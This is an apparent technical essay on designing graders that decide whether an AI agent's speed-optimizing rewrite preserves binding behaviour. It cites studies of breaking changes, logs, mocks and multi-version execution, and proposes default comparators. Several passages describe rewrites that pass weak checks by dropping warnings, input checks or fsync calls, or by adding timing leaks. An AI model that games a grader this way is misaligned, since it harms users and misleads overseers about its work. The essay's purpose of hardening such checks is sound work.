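Studies of library upgrades show which kinds of behaviour break users in practice. A review of 97 studies by the same group as *Who Broke Me?*, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), gives the breakdown of the 296 incompatibilities that Mostafa and colleagues found:

| What changed | Incompatibilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Return values | 162 | 54.7% |
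| Exceptions | 105 | 35.5% |
| Internal state or side effects | 29 | 9.8% |

A grader that compared only return values would have missed the other 45%. The counts are much weaker evidence about logs and warnings, which have no category of their own. A regression test reveals only changes in what it checks, so if library tests seldom check log lines, those lines could change in every release without appearing in the table.

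How often an incompatibility appears in tests is also a poor guide to harm. Mostafa and colleagues collected 126 bug reports about incompatible upgrades and found that the bugs had a different distribution from the incompatibilities in the libraries' tests. The review reports that detecting 36% of the incompatibilities required a non-trivial assertion, such as one that examines an object's contents or state. Incompatibilities of this kind caused 60 of 112 client bugs (54%), so changes that simple checks miss were over-represented among those that hurt users.

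In *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024) took 8,086 Java projects whose tests passed, upgraded 30,548 dependencies one at a time, and ran the projects' tests after each upgrade. They repeated failing test suites ten times to filter out unreliable tests and excluded failures caused by changes to the interface itself. Behavioural changes broke tests in 704 upgrades, or 2.30%.

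About two thirds of these breakages came in minor or patch releases, which by convention should be compatible. That convention is a kind of contract, but users who trusted the version number still hit breakages.

After removing duplicates, Jayasuriya and colleagues classified 1,043 test failures. In 618 of them the program threw an exception or hit another error, and in 425 an assertion failed. These results are consistent with the table, where return values come first, because Mostafa and colleagues counted what changed in the library, while Jayasuriya and colleagues counted how the user's tests failed. For example, a library function that starts returning an empty value may cause an exception in its caller a few lines later.

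The 2.30% is probably an underestimate, since a project's tests don't cover everything it uses. About 43% of the projects the researchers considered had no tests and never entered the sample. Even so, the figure suggests that a given project relies on only a small part of each library, whereas Hyrum's law concerns all users together.

Neither study gives a rate that a grader could apply to an agent's patches. Library developers often change behaviour on purpose, to fix a bug or add a feature, whereas an agent optimizing code is supposed to preserve it.

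### Showing that dependence exists and deserves protection

Hyrum's law becomes a usable ground for treating a behaviour as binding if somebody has to show that a person or program depends on the behaviour and that this dependence deserves protection.

Sharma and Lam's *Detecting Exception-Related Behavioural Breaking Changes with UnCheckGuard* gives a good model for the existence part. Their tool looks for exceptions that a new version of a Java library can throw and the old version couldn't. A new exception matters to a project only if that project can trigger it, so the tool checks whether values the project passes to the library can reach the code that throws the exception.

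The networking library httpcore began to reject empty host names. The change did not affect projects that always supplied a real host name, but Sharma and Lam found one that used an empty string by default, and they wrote a test in which the upgrade made it fail. Of the 302 libraries they studied, 120 had relevant new exceptions, which could affect 1,708 places in client code. These places are candidates, and Sharma and Lam wrote tests by hand to confirm that clients could trigger such exceptions.

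Calls in source code are the easiest evidence to search for. Dependence on a log line or a warning usually shows up elsewhere:

| Evidence | What it might show for the price file | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Callers and their tests | a report that needs the rows in file order | callers in other repositories |
| Log parsers | a script that counts one log line per row | someone who reads the log by eye |
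| Alert rules | an alarm when more than 50 rows are malformed | checks that people make by hand |
| Documentation and agreements | an audit rule that requires a record of each row, or a fee for each currency request | habits that nobody wrote down |

An alarm triggered by the warnings would be strong evidence against Rewrite B, because it would stop firing while malformed rows kept arriving. If the maintainer searches and finds nothing, the conclusion depends on where they could look. The shop can inspect its own monitoring, but a benchmark built from a public repository seldom includes the alert rules of the companies that run the code.

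Existing dependence doesn't always deserve protection. Srivastava's test program depended on a call that the standard allows compilers to omit. The review describes how a new default setting for one type of model in the machine-learning library scikit-learn raised accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 in an example. The change broke compatibility, but few users would want the old result back.

Tests can also depend on behaviour that there is no longer good reason to preserve. Chen, Bi and colleagues built a benchmark in which agents repair projects after a library changes its behaviour. Because the change may be intentional, a correct repair can fail a test written for the old behaviour. They therefore score each repair with the updated tests from a reference fix.

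Feathers argues that compatibility is a choice, and that if developers don't make it, users can force them to preserve things they never meant to offer. He recommends narrow contracts and, where possible, designs that stop users from relying on anything outside them. His example is a developer who made sure clients couldn't depend on the order of fields in a response. A grader could respect that decision by using a comparator that ignores field order.

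However, narrow contracts leave users with more of the work of adapting to changes. Mostafa and colleagues found that client developers made 67% of the fixes for client bugs caused by incompatible libraries. The fixes were mostly simple, but someone had to find the problem first. In the lodash library for JavaScript, a function that used to return three random elements began to return one, and a chat-bot plugin that relied on it failed six tests. *Who Broke Me?* reports that the error messages pointed only to the test file, not to lodash.

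Running time is the clearest case where a speed grader has to override a caller's dependence. Some caller may well rely on the price function being slow, for example by starting another job that happens to finish before it. But the shop asked for a faster function, so the grader can't penalize the rewrite for changing the running time. That request doesn't permit the agent to drop the warnings.

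## Exceptions, logs, warnings, allocation and call order, one by one

The shop asked for a faster function, so the grader should allow running time to change, though code that handles secrets may need an exception. For each of the other behaviours, the grader's maintainer needs to know who relies on it, which legitimate optimizations change it, and what damage can be detected only by checking it. The comparator should reject that damage and accept those optimizations.

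### Exceptions

Programs rely mainly on an exception's type. A caller might retry after a `TimeoutError` and give up after a `PermissionError` without reading the message. The message is usually for the person who reads the error report.

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java snippets for readability, five times in a row. They ran unit tests on the 154 snippets that had usable ones. The model never saw the tests, and some failed only because it had reworded an exception message that a test checked word for word. The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and corrected a few tests, which left 1,070 failures in 59,489 test runs (1.8%). Some of these came from the test setup and also occurred with the original code.

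False alarms over wording were therefore rare in this study, probably because few unit tests check a message's exact text. A grader that recorded every exception and compared the messages exactly would be much more likely to reject a harmless rewording.

An optimization can also change which exception is raised. Suppose a stricter price function checks rows one at a time and raises an exception at the first bad row instead of skipping it. If row 20 has a negative price and row 400 has an unknown currency, it raises the price exception. A faster version that checks the whole currency column first raises the currency exception. Both versions reject the file, and they raise the same exception on any file with a single fault. A grader can accept either type when an input has several faults and require an exact match when it has one.

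The moment of failure also matters if the function has effects before it fails. If the stricter function saves each row to a database as it goes, the original saves 19 rows before failing at row 20, while the faster version saves none. The exceptions could match even though the databases differ, so the grader should compare the state each version leaves after an exception as well as after a normal return.

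An agent can gain a little speed by deleting an input check, and the resulting breakage shows up only in exceptions. Valid inputs give the same results as before, but on an invalid one the original raises an exception and the rewrite returns a plausible number. Peitek and colleagues found that real failures typically affected edge cases such as empty input, so a grader that runs only well-formed workloads will record no exceptions from either version and treat them as matching.

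Reading the code can partly make up for missing inputs. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 refactor 450 Java files, then ran static checks on the results. One check looks for empty `catch` blocks, which discard errors silently. Another looks for changes to important calls that assert a condition or report a failure, and the models did make such changes. These checks don't need an input that triggers the error, but they can flag harmless edits because they examine the text of the code. Waseem and colleagues also say that passing the checks doesn't prove equivalence.

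For exceptions, a reasonable default is to compare the exact type and ignore the message. The grader should accept a subtype only if the maintainer has checked the callers. A handler for a general type also catches its subtypes, but a caller may handle the two separately. In Python, for example, `FileNotFoundError` is a subtype of `OSError`, and a caller with a separate handler for each would run different code if one replaced the other. Numeric error codes should match exactly because programs read them. Messages should match when a program parses them, and the grader can then compare just the part that the program extracts, such as a row number.

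### Changes to the caller's data

When a Python program passes a list to a function, the function receives the same list rather than a copy. If the function sorts the list in place, the caller's list changes order too. Sorting in place saves the time and memory of a copy, so an agent trying to make code faster may choose it. A caller that still needs the original order will then get wrong results later, possibly in another part of the program.

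Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found this case while checking hidden tests for small Python tasks. Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken solutions, and the tests caught 15. The sixteenth sorts the caller's list in place. There was a test for this fault, but it used a list that was already sorted, so sorting it again changed nothing.

The task's specification didn't require the function to leave its argument unchanged, so Gozel also flagged the test as unjustified. Every solution passed this useless test, which raised the scores. In Gozel's main experiment, AI-written solutions to the task passed an average of 68% of the hidden tests in one run and 67% in the other. Without this test, the averages fall to 52% and 51%. If a grader compares an observable only on inputs that can't reveal a difference, the code looks more thoroughly checked than it is.

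Gozel's remedy is to count a hidden test as *reachable* only if some known broken solution fails it while passing all the visible tests. Twelve of the 13 hidden tests were reachable. A grader's maintainer could test each binding observable in the same way, by creating a rewrite that changes only that behaviour and confirming that the grader rejects it.

To compare arguments, the grader gives each version its own copy of the same input and compares the two copies after the call. The inputs should include unsorted lists and lists with duplicates. The check should also catch a rewrite that returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged when the function is meant to modify its argument.

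A refactoring can change the type of stored values without changing the result of an equality test. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text-processing library, in which a custom list class converts every string it receives into a `Word` object. After an automated refactoring tool removed one method, the class used Python's built-in method instead and stored plain strings. The program raised no exception. `Word` is a kind of string that inherits the ordinary comparison, so the old and new lists would be equal under `==`. Code that later called a method found only on `Word` objects would fail.

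Comparing every type exactly is too strict. In the study by Peitek and colleagues, GPT-5.1 changed a function's return type from `ArrayList`, a particular kind of Java list, to the general type `List`. A test that required `ArrayList` failed, although the reviewers considered the change reasonable. The grader should compare types only where callers can use the difference, which is more often true of a container's elements than of the container itself.

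Some sharing of data shows up only after the function returns. In numpy, a slice of an array is a *view*, which shares the original array's memory. Returning a view is much faster than returning a copy, and both contain the same numbers. But if the caller changes the view, the original array also changes. The grader can detect this by writing to the returned array and checking whether the input changed. Returning a view is harmless if every caller only reads the result.

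### Log lines

People read logs when something goes wrong, and so does a good deal of software. Shang, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *An exploratory study of the evolution of communicated information*, describe tools that use logs to plan server capacity, monitor system health, detect unusual behaviour and find performance problems. These tools usually depend on log lines having a particular form. When the developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, renamed "task" to "attempt", monitoring tools failed.

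Shang and colleagues ran a fixed workload on 10 releases of Hadoop, 5 of the PostgreSQL database and 9 of a large commercial application. They exercised the same features each time, so any change in the logs came from the software's development. In the most disruptive Hadoop releases, only 38.7% of the kinds of log line were unchanged from the release before, and in one release 21.5% were modified versions of earlier ones.

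Changes to log lines fall into three groups, based on how much trouble a careful developer or tool could have avoided. Avoidable changes reword a line or add redundant information. Recoverable changes add new information that a robust parser can skip. Unavoidable changes delete information, merge several lines or split one.

| System | Avoidable | Recoverable | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | 71.8% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
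| Commercial application | 40.7% | 52.5% | 6.8% |
| PostgreSQL | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |

For the commercial application, Shang and colleagues examined modifications only among the 40 most frequent kinds of log line, so its row gives little information about rare kinds.

According to *KELP* (2026), a paper on parsing logs from shared cloud systems, a single update that changes a log format can break the parsing and force people to rewrite the rules by hand. *EvLog* (Huo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains how rewording can also set off false alerts. Many tools that look for unusual log lines predict which kinds of line should come next, and they report a reworded line as a fault because it matches none of the predictions.

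Huo and colleagues compared the logs of versions 2.4.0 and 3.0.3 of Spark, another data-processing system, on the same benchmark workloads:

| Change between the versions | Share of logging statements in the code | Share of log messages in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.12% | 91.16% |
| Inserted | 12.69% | 0.07% |
| Reworded | 1.49% | 8.75% |
| Removed | 9.70% | 0.02% |

Developers reworded very few logging statements, but those few produced a large share of the output. The inserted and removed statements hardly ever ran. A grader that runs a typical workload would therefore detect most of the rewording and almost none of the removals. Shang and colleagues similarly found that fewer than 10% of the logging statements in Hadoop and PostgreSQL produced output under their workloads. To catch a deleted error message, the grader would have to trigger the error or check the patch for removed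 logging statements.

Exact text is still a poor comparator for log messages, because it would reject improvements to their formatting, style or spelling. In a replication study of logging code, Chen and Jiang found that developers updated log messages more often for these reasons than to keep up with changes in features. However, an agent that has to make code faster seldom needs to correct the spelling of a log message. It may well need to write fewer log lines, since logging takes time. For a speed grader, binding the wording would therefore probably cause fewer false alarms than binding the number of lines.

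A grader can compare logs with a technique that Shang and colleagues used. It replaces the parts of each line that vary and keeps the fixed text, so "time = 1, Trying to launch, TaskID = 01A" and "time = 2, Trying to launch, TaskID = 077" become two instances of one event. The grader can then compare the set of events and their severity levels, and ignore how often each event occurs. It should also ignore order between threads because, as Huo and colleagues point out, lines from different threads can interleave differently when the same job runs twice. This comparison discards the variable parts, so if an auditor needs a record of every product, the grader has to compare the product codes as well.

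A breakage that appears only in the log usually involves missing evidence. The returned prices are right, but nobody can later work out which exchange rate the function applied to which product. Matching logs don't prove that behaviour is unchanged, either. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, notes that simple consistency checks don't reliably detect a change in the code's behaviour when the log message stays plausible. Suppose a version of Rewrite A fetched only three exchange rates but kept all 10,000 log lines, including 9,988 that reported "fetched exchange rate". The logs would match, but most of those 9,988 lines would be false.

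Researchers disagree about whether log changes count as changes in behaviour. Shen and Bazzi (2015), in *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates*, treat logging changes as irrelevant to whether two programs are equivalent. Oliveira and colleagues gave their language model conflicting instructions. One passage treats any added logging as a possible change in behaviour, but another counts it only if the interface's contract includes it.

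A workable default is to treat log events at the warning and error levels as binding and let routine progress lines change. That would accept Rewrite A's single summary line, but it might have missed the Hadoop renaming, so it is too loose for widely used infrastructure whose logs feed other people's tools. For such infrastructure, the grader should treat events at every level as binding unless the maintainer knows that nobody reads them.

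### Warnings on stderr

A warning means the program carried on despite a problem. People see warnings at a terminal, but some build systems also stop at any warning, and some schedulers send an email when a job prints something. If the price function stops reporting malformed rows, the table looks the same, and products missing from it may stay missing until a customer complains.

Exact text is a particularly bad way to compare Python's built-in warnings. The printed form includes a file name and a line number, so adding one line near the top of a file can change the text of every warning below it. By default, Python also shows an identical warning from the same line only once per process. If the grader runs the two versions one after the other in the same process, the second may print fewer warnings for that reason alone. It is safer to run each version in a fresh process and record the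 warnings through Python's warning system, with repeat suppression turned off. The grader can then compare the warnings' counts and categories, such as `DeprecationWarning` for features that will be removed.

Counts cause trouble of their own when an agent replaces a loop with an operation on whole arrays. A loop that divides by zero 12 times may warn 12 times, while the equivalent numpy operation on an array warns once. In the price file, a rewrite might replace 12 separate warnings with one that lists all 12 row numbers. The user loses nothing, but the count has changed. A fourth comparator avoids this by extracting the row numbers and comparing the two sets. The table shows how the four comparators treat different ways of changing the warnings:

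| Change to the 12 warnings | Any warning at all | Category and count | Rows reported | Exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| One warning that lists all 12 rows | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Only the first malformed row reported | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| All removed, as in Rewrite B | reject | reject | reject | reject |

Comparing the reported rows gives the best verdicts here, but someone has to write a rule to find the row numbers. Comparing category and count requires no knowledge of the program, so it is the better default for a grader that covers many repositories. The maintainer can replace it where vectorized rewrites, which process whole columns at once, cause false alarms.

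A warning's wording matters only if a program reads it. Shen and Bazzi call prompts, the messages a program uses to ask for input, a replaceable part of the program's meaning, and they accept improved wording only when the client is a human. It seems reasonable to treat warnings the same way. A script that searches stderr for the phrase "malformed row" would be a reason to treat that phrase as binding.

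### Memory

A grader can record how many times the program allocates memory, its peak memory use, and whether it runs out of memory, but it should treat these three measurements differently.

Hardly anyone relies on the number of allocations, and reducing it is one of the most common optimizations. The C++ standard requires compilers to preserve every byte a program writes to a file, yet it lets them omit allocation calls. A grader should limit the number of allocations only where allocation itself causes harm. Audio software, for example, often avoids allocating memory while it plays sound, because a slow allocation can cause an audible gap.

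Peak memory use matters to whoever runs the program, because a server may give each process a fixed amount of memory or run 20 copies side by side. Many fast programs use more memory than slow ones because they store results they would otherwise recompute, or load a whole file instead of reading one row at a time. Some increase is reasonable in exchange for speed, but without a limit the agent could speed up the program by using more memory than the operator can spare.

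Equality makes no sense for peak use, since even two runs of the same program rarely have exactly the same peak. A budget works better. If $M_s(x)$ and $M_t(x)$ are the peaks of the original and the rewrite on input $x$, the grader can require

$$M_t(x) \leq (1 + \alpha)\,M_s(x) + \beta$$

The fraction $\alpha$ allows for growth in proportion to the original's use. The constant $\beta$ covers fixed overheads, such as loading an extra library, that would otherwise make every rewrite of a small program fail. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 50$ MB, a program that used 200 MB may use up to 300 MB. These values are illustrative, and a maintainer should choose the actual ones based on the deployed system's spare memory.

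The budget is one-sided, so a rewrite that uses less memory always passes. As with tolerances, the baseline should remain the original program over several rounds. If each round used the previous rewrite as its baseline, five rounds with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$ could triple the memory use, since $1.25^5 \approx 3.05$.

A single call can't reveal memory that the program never releases. Rewrite C keeps a finished table for every file name it has processed. If each table takes 5 MB and the shop processes 2,000 differently named files a day, the program accumulates 10 GB a day, though its peak on the first call may be barely higher than the original's. To detect this, the grader can measure memory after 1, 10 and 100 calls with differently named files and check whether it keeps rising. A cache with a fixed maximum size would level off and pass.

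Running out of memory changes how the program ends. Python may raise a `MemoryError`, or the operating system may kill the process before it can clean up. The grader should run both versions under the real deployment's memory limit, with realistically sized inputs. If the original finishes, the rewrite must finish too. This condition should be binding even when the grader lets the rewrite use more memory than the original, because a rewrite can stay within 125% of the original's memory and still cross the limit at which the server kills it.

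Recording allocations slows a program down, so the grader should measure memory and time in separate runs. The memory budget can remain a constraint even if the grader also rewards lower memory use, as SWE-Opt does.

### Order and number of calls

Most speedups change the order or number of calls. *Caching* stores an answer and reuses it, which removes later calls. *Batching* combines many small requests into one large one, which moves some of them earlier or later. Both are legitimate when the affected calls *commute*, meaning that swapping them makes no difference.

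To make this precise, let $\sigma$ be the state of the world before the calls, including files and databases. Let $a_r(\sigma)$ be the answer that call $a$ gives in that state, and $a_s(\sigma)$ the state it leaves behind. Calls $a$ and $b$ commute in $\sigma$ when

$$a_r(\sigma) = a_r(b_s(\sigma)), \qquad b_r(\sigma) = b_r(a_s(\sigma)), \qquad b_s(a_s(\sigma)) = a_s(b_s(\sigma))$$

The first two conditions require each call to return the same result whether it runs first or second. The last requires the final state to be the same in both orders.

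| Two calls | Do they commute? |
|---|---|
| Read the euro rate; read the dollar rate | Yes, because neither changes anything |
| Read an item's stock level; reduce it by one | No, because the answer to the read depends on the order |
| Add one to a counter, twice, ignoring the answers | Yes |
| Add one to a counter, twice, using each new total as an invoice number | No, because the two callers would swap numbers |
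| Write to two different files | Yes, unless another program reads both while they change |

Batching can introduce bugs. Suppose a program handles each order by reading the stock level and then reducing it. An agent speeds it up by reading all the stock levels first in one request. If two customers order the last item, the program now sees one in stock for both orders, and the shop sells it twice. A test in which every order is for a different item would still pass.

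A repeated call can be removed only if, besides commuting, it returns the same answer and repeating it has no effect that anybody needs. Rewrite A's three currency requests are enough as long as the exchange rates stay constant. Making fewer requests also saves money if the currency service charges for each one, but the 9,985 missing requests would violate a contract that requires a recorded request for each sale.

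A rewrite can also make the same calls too quickly. Sending all 9,988 requests in parallel would be fast, but many services refuse clients that exceed a certain rate. A stand-in for the service that answers instantly would never reveal this problem, so the grader can have it enforce the real service's rate limit.

Batching requests can also change how much data a failure loses. If the original makes one request per row, a failed request may lose only that row, whereas a rewrite that sends a single batch may lose the whole table. The grader can check for this by making the stand-in fail once and comparing what the two versions return.

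Existing unit tests often check calls much more strictly than any of this requires, using *mocks*, stand-in objects that record which of their methods the program calls. Eagle (2015), in Google's *Testing on the Toilet* series, argues against such "change-detector tests". In Eagle's example, a function passes a piece of work to one component and then to another. The test replaces both components with mocks and verifies that the function calls them in that order. The test therefore restates the function's code, and any restructuring of the function makes it fail, even if the result is still correct.

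Two readers disagreed in the comments under Eagle's post. One argued that when the second component needs the first one's result, checking the calls is the quickest way to gain confidence, especially in a system with many services. The other replied that the test would still pass if somebody completely changed the first component, because a mock replaces it, even though the function might no longer work. If both are right about their own cases, such tests produce both false alarms and missed breakage.

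An earlier post on the Google Testing Blog (2013) gives an easy rule to apply: a test "typically shouldn't need to change if the code's user-facing behavior doesn't change". The test's setup code may still have to change, for instance when a class needs an additional component. These posts report engineers' experience without error rates, but they are consistent with ChangeGuard's results, where altered function calls caused most of the false alarms.

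A grader that uses a repository's own tests also runs their mock checks, so it can make the order of internal calls binding even if nobody decided it should be. The maintainer can find many of these checks by searching the tests for functions that verify mock calls. For each one, they can either confirm that the order matters or replace the check with one on the result.

For calls to outside systems, a suitable comparator checks the order of two calls only if swapping them can change the result. The grader can approximate this by grouping calls according to the file, database record or service they affect. It then checks the order of writes within each group and the position of each read relative to those writes. This approximation fails when order matters across groups. For example, a program might save a purchase in one system and then email the customer from another. Reversing these calls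 is harmless unless the save fails, in which case the customer gets a confirmation for a purchase that doesn't exist. The maintainer has to list such pairs by hand.

### Files, network and system calls

A *system call* is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network. Recording all of them gives a detailed trace, but most of the detail depends on the implementation. A program that reads a 1 MB file in 4 KB pieces makes 256 read calls. Reading it in a single call is a good optimization, but a comparison of full traces would reject it.

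The alternative is to compare the final state, meaning which files exist, what they contain, who may read them, and what any database contains. Shen and Bazzi use a similar boundary in their study of updates to three server programs, including the file server vsftpd, where the new version takes over while users of the old version are still connected. Their specifications cover inputs, outputs and external state, which includes the file system, and exclude speed and internal state. They count files as external because a user with stored data would consider it a violation if the program refused access to that data. In their framework, reordering or duplicating statements leaves two programs equivalent, provided the outputs are the same.

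Comparing final state also reveals problems that return values don't, such as temporary files that the rewrite leaves behind or a saved file that other users can now read. The comparison should leave out details like modification times, which differ between any two runs.

Some serious breakages, though, don't change the final state. To save a file safely, a program often writes a temporary copy, asks the operating system to put the data on the disk (`fsync` on Unix systems), and then renames the copy to replace the old file. The `fsync` step can take longer than all the others together, so an agent that deletes it can get a large speedup, and every file still looks right at the end of the test. If the power fails at the wrong moment in production, the data may be lost. Writing directly over the old file is also faster, but another program that reads the file during the save could find half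 of it missing.

The grader can catch these cases without the full trace. It can record a short list of calls that protect data, including `fsync`, renaming, locking and permission changes, and check that the rewrite still makes them in the required order. It could also stop the program at random points and check that the file contains either the complete old version or the complete new one. This tests directly for a half-written file and lets the agent use another safe method. The `fsync` check is still necessary because the operating system keeps running after the program stops and can still write the data to disk, which it couldn't do in a power failure.

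Network requests take effect on somebody else's machine, where the grader can't inspect the final state, so a stand-in service has to record them. Requests that change something, such as placing an order or taking a payment, should match exactly in content and number. Requests that only read can match as a set, with an upper limit on how many the program sends. By default, the grader should reject a rewrite that contacts a server the original never contacted, since making code faster is seldom a reason to do so.

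### Timing as a security property

A grader normally rewards any reduction in running time. But in code that handles secrets, making the code run faster on some inputs than on others can create a security hole.

The obvious way to check a 16-byte access token is to compare its bytes from left to right and stop at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the response time learns how many leading bytes were right. They try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes slightly longer, and move on to the next byte. This needs at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses, each repeated enough times to average out the noise, whereas a blind search would have to cover $256^{16} = 2^{128}$ possibilities.

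*Constant-time* code prevents timing leaks by doing the same amount of work whatever the secret is. When checking a 16-byte secret, for example, it compares all 16 bytes before reporting the result. An agent trying to make the code faster may see some of those comparisons as unnecessary and stop the loop at the first mismatch. The new version returns the same answer on every input, writes the same log and uses the same memory, so a grader can detect the leak only by checking timing.

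Comparing the rewrite's running time with the original's doesn't help either, because a rewrite that is twice as fast on every token is perfectly safe. The grader has to compare the rewrite with itself under different secrets. If $T_t(x, k)$ is the rewrite's running time on public input $x$ with secret $k$, the requirement is that for all secrets $k$ and $k'$,

$$T_t(x, k) \approx T_t(x, k')$$

where the sign means that the measured times have the same distribution. In the example, $x$ is the attacker's guess and $k$ is the correct token. The grader could time a fixed guess against tokens that share its first 15 bytes and against tokens that share none. A clear difference is good evidence of a leak. The absence of one is weaker evidence, since an attacker may be able to take many more measurements than the grader.

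Oliveira and colleagues include timing among the observable behaviours when they define equivalence, while Shen and Bazzi exclude how fast a program produces its output. For most code, a speed grader has to leave timing out of the binding behaviours. If code handles passwords, keys or tokens, it is safest to exclude it from the optimization tasks. If the agent may edit such code, the grader should at least check that calls to constant-time functions, such as Python's `hmac.compare_digest`, are still there.

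### Default comparators

The table gives a default to start from for each kind of behaviour. None of the studies tested these comparators in a code-improvement grader, so a study named in the last column supports only part of the reasoning for that default. "Proposal" marks a default based on reasoning alone.

| Observable | Default comparator | Condition that justifies a stricter one | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
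| Exceptions | exact type, message ignored | a program reads the message or an error code | Peitek and colleagues on wording; the rest is a proposal |
| Caller's data | same contents and element types after the call | callers modify the returned value, so shared memory matters | Gozel on test inputs, Oliveira and colleagues on types; the rest is a proposal |
| Log lines | same set of events at warning level and above | outside tools or auditors read the routine lines | Shang and colleagues and Huo and colleagues on harm to tools; the cut-off is a proposal |
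| Warnings | same categories and counts | a script parses the text | proposal |
| Allocation count | not compared | allocation itself causes harm, as in real-time audio | proposal |
| Peak memory | one-sided budget relative to the original | many copies share a machine with little memory to spare | proposal |
| Memory exhaustion | must finish under the deployment's limit wherever the original does | production inputs are larger than the grader can run, so a safety margin is needed | proposal |
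| Order of calls | same order for outside calls that don't commute, internal calls ignored | a protocol or audit rule fixes the full order | Eagle on internal calls; the rest is a proposal |
| Number of calls | exact for calls that change something, an upper limit for reads | someone needs a record of every read | proposal |
| Files and system calls | same final state | data must survive a crash, or other programs read the files during the run | Shen and Bazzi on files as external state; the rest is a proposal |
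| Network requests | same destinations, with reads compared as a set | the service depends on the order or rate of requests | proposal |
| Timing | free to change | the code handles secrets, so its running time must not depend on them | proposal |

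## Separating run-to-run variation from real change

Even the lenient comparators in that table can reject an unchanged program. If a grader runs the original price function twice, the log lines will have different timestamps, and the exchange rates may have moved between runs. The more behaviours a grader compares, the more of this variation it picks up.

| What varies | Where it could show up for the price file | What the grader can hold fixed |
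|---|---|---|
| Clock | timestamps on log lines | a simulated clock with the same start time for both versions |
| Process identifier | log prefixes, names of temporary files | a fresh container, where process numbers start again |
| Hash order | the order in which Python loops over a set of currency codes | Python's hash seed |
| Thread scheduling | the order of rows when several threads fetch rates | the number of threads, which helps only partly |
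| Random numbers | which rows a spot check samples | the generator's seed |
| Network replies | exchange rates and every price computed from them | recorded replies from a stand-in service |

### The arithmetic of accidental differences

Suppose that each comparison of one observable on one input has a probability $p$ of differing by accident. With $k$ observables and $n$ inputs, a grader that rejects on any difference will reject an unchanged program with probability

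$$1 - (1 - p)^{kn}$$

if the accidents are independent. Ten observables and 50 inputs make 500 comparisons. If $p$ is 0.1%, the grader rejects an unchanged program about 39% of the time, since $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$. With three observables it would be 14%. To get the rate for ten observables down to 1%, accidents would have to be 50 times rarer, at about 1 in 50,000 comparisons.

Chance differences often occur together, because one late network reply can change the log, the warnings and the order of calls. If all ten observables on an input always differed together, the grader would have only 50 independent chances to go wrong, and the probability of at least one error would fall to 4.9%. However the differences are correlated, that probability can't exceed 500 × 0.1% = 50%.

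The same arithmetic applies to unit tests. SWE-fficiency runs an average of about 54,000 per task, so if each one failed by accident once in a million runs, about 5% of unchanged programs would fail at least one.

For real servers, 0.1% can be very optimistic. In *Efficient Online Validation With Delta Execution* (2009), Tucek, Xiong and Zhou ran ten programs side by side with patched copies. All ten should have passed, but a plain comparison of outputs flagged eight. Two patches to the Apache web server failed because Apache puts a random tag in its replies. A smaller web server failed because of timestamps, a chess program because its thinking output varied slightly between runs, and a DNS cache because of timing and random transaction numbers. Tucek and colleagues thought someone could write a detector for these five.

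The other three were much harder. In the MySQL database and a ray tracer, threads took turns in a different order on each run, so the output changed while remaining correct. OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, exchanges random numbers with the client at the start of each connection. The client saw only the original copy's numbers, so its replies were invalid for the patched copy, which reported an error and stopped. Ignoring the random field wouldn't have helped, because the variation had spread to later inputs.

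### Fixing the environment first

The grader should remove as much variation as possible before comparing versions. For the price function, it can start each version in an identical fresh container, with the same simulated clock, seeds and stand-in for the currency service. Jiang and colleagues also control random seeds and use a sandbox when they test obfuscators.

This has to come before any search for unstable fields. With the real currency service in place, the search could flag the whole price column as unstable, and a grader that ignored unstable fields would then discard the function's main result.

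Fixed settings can hide problems, though, because one hash seed gives one order, and a rewrite that works only in that order would pass. The grader can instead run both versions with each of several seeds. A shared seed also doesn't help if the two versions draw random numbers in a different order. The original might draw all the numbers for one row before moving to the next, while a vectorized rewrite draws them a column at a time. The same seed then gives different but valid samples, so the grader has to compare frequencies, as it would for a function that shuffles a list.

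A speed grader should also time code in separate runs. When Tucek and colleagues ran two copies and the comparison on one machine, competition for resources slowed the original by up to 2.6 times.

### Multi-version execution

Fixing the environment by hand only works for sources of variation someone has thought of. *Multi-version execution* can deal with many sources at once. It runs several versions of a program in parallel and usually synchronizes them at their system calls. *VARAN the Unbelievable* (Hosek and Cadar, 2015) describes a system in which one version, the leader, makes the real system calls and writes the results to a shared buffer. The other versions read those results instead of making the calls themselves, so all versions get the same time and the same network replies.

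Linux programs can make some clock readings without an ordinary system call, and Hosek and Cadar note that many earlier monitors couldn't intercept these readings. Programs often use the clock to generate random numbers, so a grader that records only ordinary system calls can miss a common source of variation. Sharing system call results also doesn't control the order in which threads run, so a multithreaded program may still make its calls in a different order on each run.

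The bigger difficulty for a code-improvement grader is that the versions must make matching calls, and many optimizations, including Rewrite A, change the calls. Hosek and Cadar describe two common mismatches, in which one version makes an extra call or merges several calls into one, for example by replacing two writes with one. Their system lets users define rules that permit such differences.

Pina, Grumberg and colleagues (2017), in *A DSL Approach to Reconcile Equivalent Divergent Program Executions*, designed a small language for these rules. For instance, `nothing => gettimeofday(_, _)` lets the new version read the time where the old one made no call. They tested the language on six pairs of releases of Redis, an in-memory database, with the releases in each pair up to 730 commits apart. All six pairs used a common set of six rules for ignoring log files. Two pairs needed no other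 rules, and the remaining four needed seven more in total.

It is encouraging that only seven rules were needed, but the workload was light, with a single client performing each operation once. Some of the rules would also be too lenient for a grader. In one pair, the newer release wrote more bytes because its protocol had changed, and one rule made the system accept the longer output. The six common rules exclude the log files from the comparison.

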